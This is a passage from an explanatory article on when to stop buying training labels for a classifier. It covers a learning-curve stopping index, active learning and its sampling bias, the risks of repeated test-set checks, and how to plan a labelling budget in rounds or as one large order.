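where K is the number of labels per class. As K grows, the effective rank settles at a fixed value and S(K) falls. Gupta recommends stopping when S(K) drops below 0.02, or once there are about 50 labels per class for every direction.

Gupta tested the rule on 49 tasks, nearly all of them image classification, by measuring how much accuracy changed each time the number of labels doubled. The threshold worked as a stopping rule only on PCA-50, which compresses raw pixels to 50 numbers. S(K) fell below 0.02 in 9 of 492 cases, all of them two-class tasks with at least 1,024 labels per class. Doubling the labels in these cases added 0.19 points on average, and stopping was right every time.

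The rule identified only nine of the 231 cases in which accuracy changed by one point or less. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 75% for the stop-or-continue decision, but its counts work out to 55%.

For CLIP and DINOv2, two pretrained image networks, S(K) never fell to 0.02 in Gupta's tests, which went up to 256 labels per class. CLIP's effective ranks of about 40 to 97 imply stopping points between 2,000 and 5,000 labels per class. For these networks, Gupta treats a fall in S(K) from about 0.3 to 0.05 only as a sign of diminishing returns.

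S(K) correlates with the next gain at 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The correlation drops to 0.32 after accounting for K, so much of it comes from the number of labels. The index doesn't reflect how far apart the classes are, and the threshold stays the same whether a label costs ten cents or $100. Gupta calibrated it for classifiers without a penalty on large weights and for classes with equal numbers of labels. The index is an easy extra check, but too weak to replace a test set.

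### When the model chooses what to label

In active learning, a team trains a model on a few labelled examples and uses it to pick the next ones to label, often those with the least certain predictions. People label them, the team retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. This can make the learning curve rise faster, especially when some classes are rare. The support desk needed about 90,000 random labels to find 900 more messages of its rare type. If one in five of the messages chosen by active learning were of that type, the desk would need only 4,500 labels.

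The learning curve depends on both the model and the method used to select examples, so a formula fitted to random samples may not describe it. *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) notes that a label's value depends on which others the team already has, which favours buying labels in sequence.

Active learning also changes the horizontal axis of the learning curve, because the examples it chooses are often ambiguous and take longer to label. In wildlife recordings, an annotator can confirm a clear call in seconds, while an unclear one may need long analysis, according to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026). Most published comparisons use data that is already labelled, so they largely ignore this extra time. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) notes that traditional stopping criteria assume every label costs the same. If active learning halves the number of labels but triples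 the time each one takes, total labelling time rises by 50%. A curve plotted against hours or dollars shows this increase.

The chosen examples are also a biased sample for judging the model. Suppose a model finds 80% of messages easy, and classifies 97% of those and 62% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but if annotators label only the hard messages, it will score 62%. The bias can hide mistakes too, because a method that picks uncertain items rarely picks those on which the model is confidently wrong. The learning curve can then flatten while the model still misclassifies a whole group of messages.

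The remedy is to measure error on randomly drawn examples. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn's stopping method draws one random example for every actively chosen one. The current model predicts the random example's label before the example joins the training set, which gives an unbiased observation of the model's error. The method uses these observations to update the probabilities of many possible error curves, and it stops when the expected fall in error is no longer worth the cost of the next labels. Every labelled example is used for training, but half of the examples are chosen at random, which gives up part of the advantage of active selection.

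### Looking too often

Checking the score after every round gives more chances to stop by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 84% and the target is 85%. On a test of 1,000 items, the measured score reaches the target about 20% of the time. If accuracy stays at 84% for five rounds and each round uses new test items, the chance that at least one score reaches the target is about 67%. Reusing the same items lowers that chance, because the scores then tend to rise and fall together. Either way, the score that triggers the stop is likely to be higher than the true accuracy.

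A team that plans to check test accuracy several times can reduce the risk of stopping too early by requiring a wider margin above its target. To be 95% sure that accuracy is above 85%, a team that checks once on a 1,000-item test needs a score of about 86.9%. A team that plans five checks can allow each a 1% risk of error instead of 5%, which raises the required score to about 87.6%. It also helps to average several training runs and to fit a curve to all the rounds instead of relying on the latest score.

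A test set also becomes less reliable when the team uses it to make choices. Suppose a team tries 20 equally accurate versions of a model, and for any two of them, exactly one is right on 8% of the 1,000 test items. The highest-scoring version will score about 1.2 points too high on average, because the team has picked the one that happens to suit those items. That error is as large as the whole gain from going from 1,000 to 2,000 labels on the example curve.

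To keep the final score unbiased, teams usually hold out two sets of labelled data. They use a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop, and a test set once, at the end, to report the score. If that score is disappointing, they have to label new test items before they can make another unbiased measurement. Any stopping rule based on scores requires validation labels, so small projects should include them in the budget.

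### When the budget must come first

Grant applications, contracts and ethics reviews often ask for a number before labelling starts. The team can't honestly supply a training-set size, but it can commit to a procedure. For the support desk, such a plan could look like this:

- Label a reserved test set of 2,000 random messages.
- Label a pilot of 1,000 training messages.
- Double the training set in each later round.
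- Stop when the forecast gain from the next doubling is worth less than its labels and its round.
- Never buy more than 8,000 training labels.

At $1 a label and $500 a round, this costs between $3,500 and $12,000. If the example curve is right, the desk stops at 4,000 training labels and spends $7,500. The cap limits spending, so the desk can set it from the project's budget without forecasting the learning curve.

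A funder can approve the maximum budget and agree in advance what happens to unspent money. A contract can set a price per label, a minimum and maximum volume, and a notice period for the next batch. An ethics committee can approve a maximum number of people whose records annotators may read, and the rule for stopping sooner. Writing the stopping rule down beforehand also makes it harder to keep labelling until a good score turns up. Before applying the rule, the team should check whether the plateau is false, for example because some labels are wrong or the model is too small.

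Working in rounds can leave annotators idle while the team waits for results. If training and testing the model take a week, and four annotators who each earn $1,000 a week have nothing to do meanwhile, a round costs $4,500 instead of $500. Some may take other work, and the team then has to train replacements. Annotators can use the gap to check old labels, or start on the next batch before the results are in. If the 500 messages in that batch turn out to be unnecessary, labelling them wastes $500, much less than the $4,000 of idle pay.

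### When one large order is better

At $4,500 a round, the support desk would lose about $1,300 by going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 and then 4,000, but it would still gain about $3,500 by going straight to 5,200 in a single order. Overshooting the best size by a factor of two costs only about $2,100, which is less than the cost of an extra round. Je and Raffel's comparison of labels and training runs also leads to a single large order when runs are expensive and labels are cheap.

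Buying all the available examples is also cheaper when mistakes are very expensive. In Weiss and Tian's forest data, using every example cost about 2.6 times as much as buying in small steps and deciding when to stop, if one point of accuracy was worth 10,000 examples. When a point was worth 200,000, using every example was 13% cheaper. The more computing time cost, the greater the advantage of a single training run over a long series of them.

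Sometimes a team can collect data only once, for example in a single field season or from patients who consent to one visit. Even then, it can often label the data in rounds, since labelling can usually wait. If the labels have to be ordered all at once, a trial of a few hundred is still worthwhile first, because a mistake in the instructions would otherwise affect every label.
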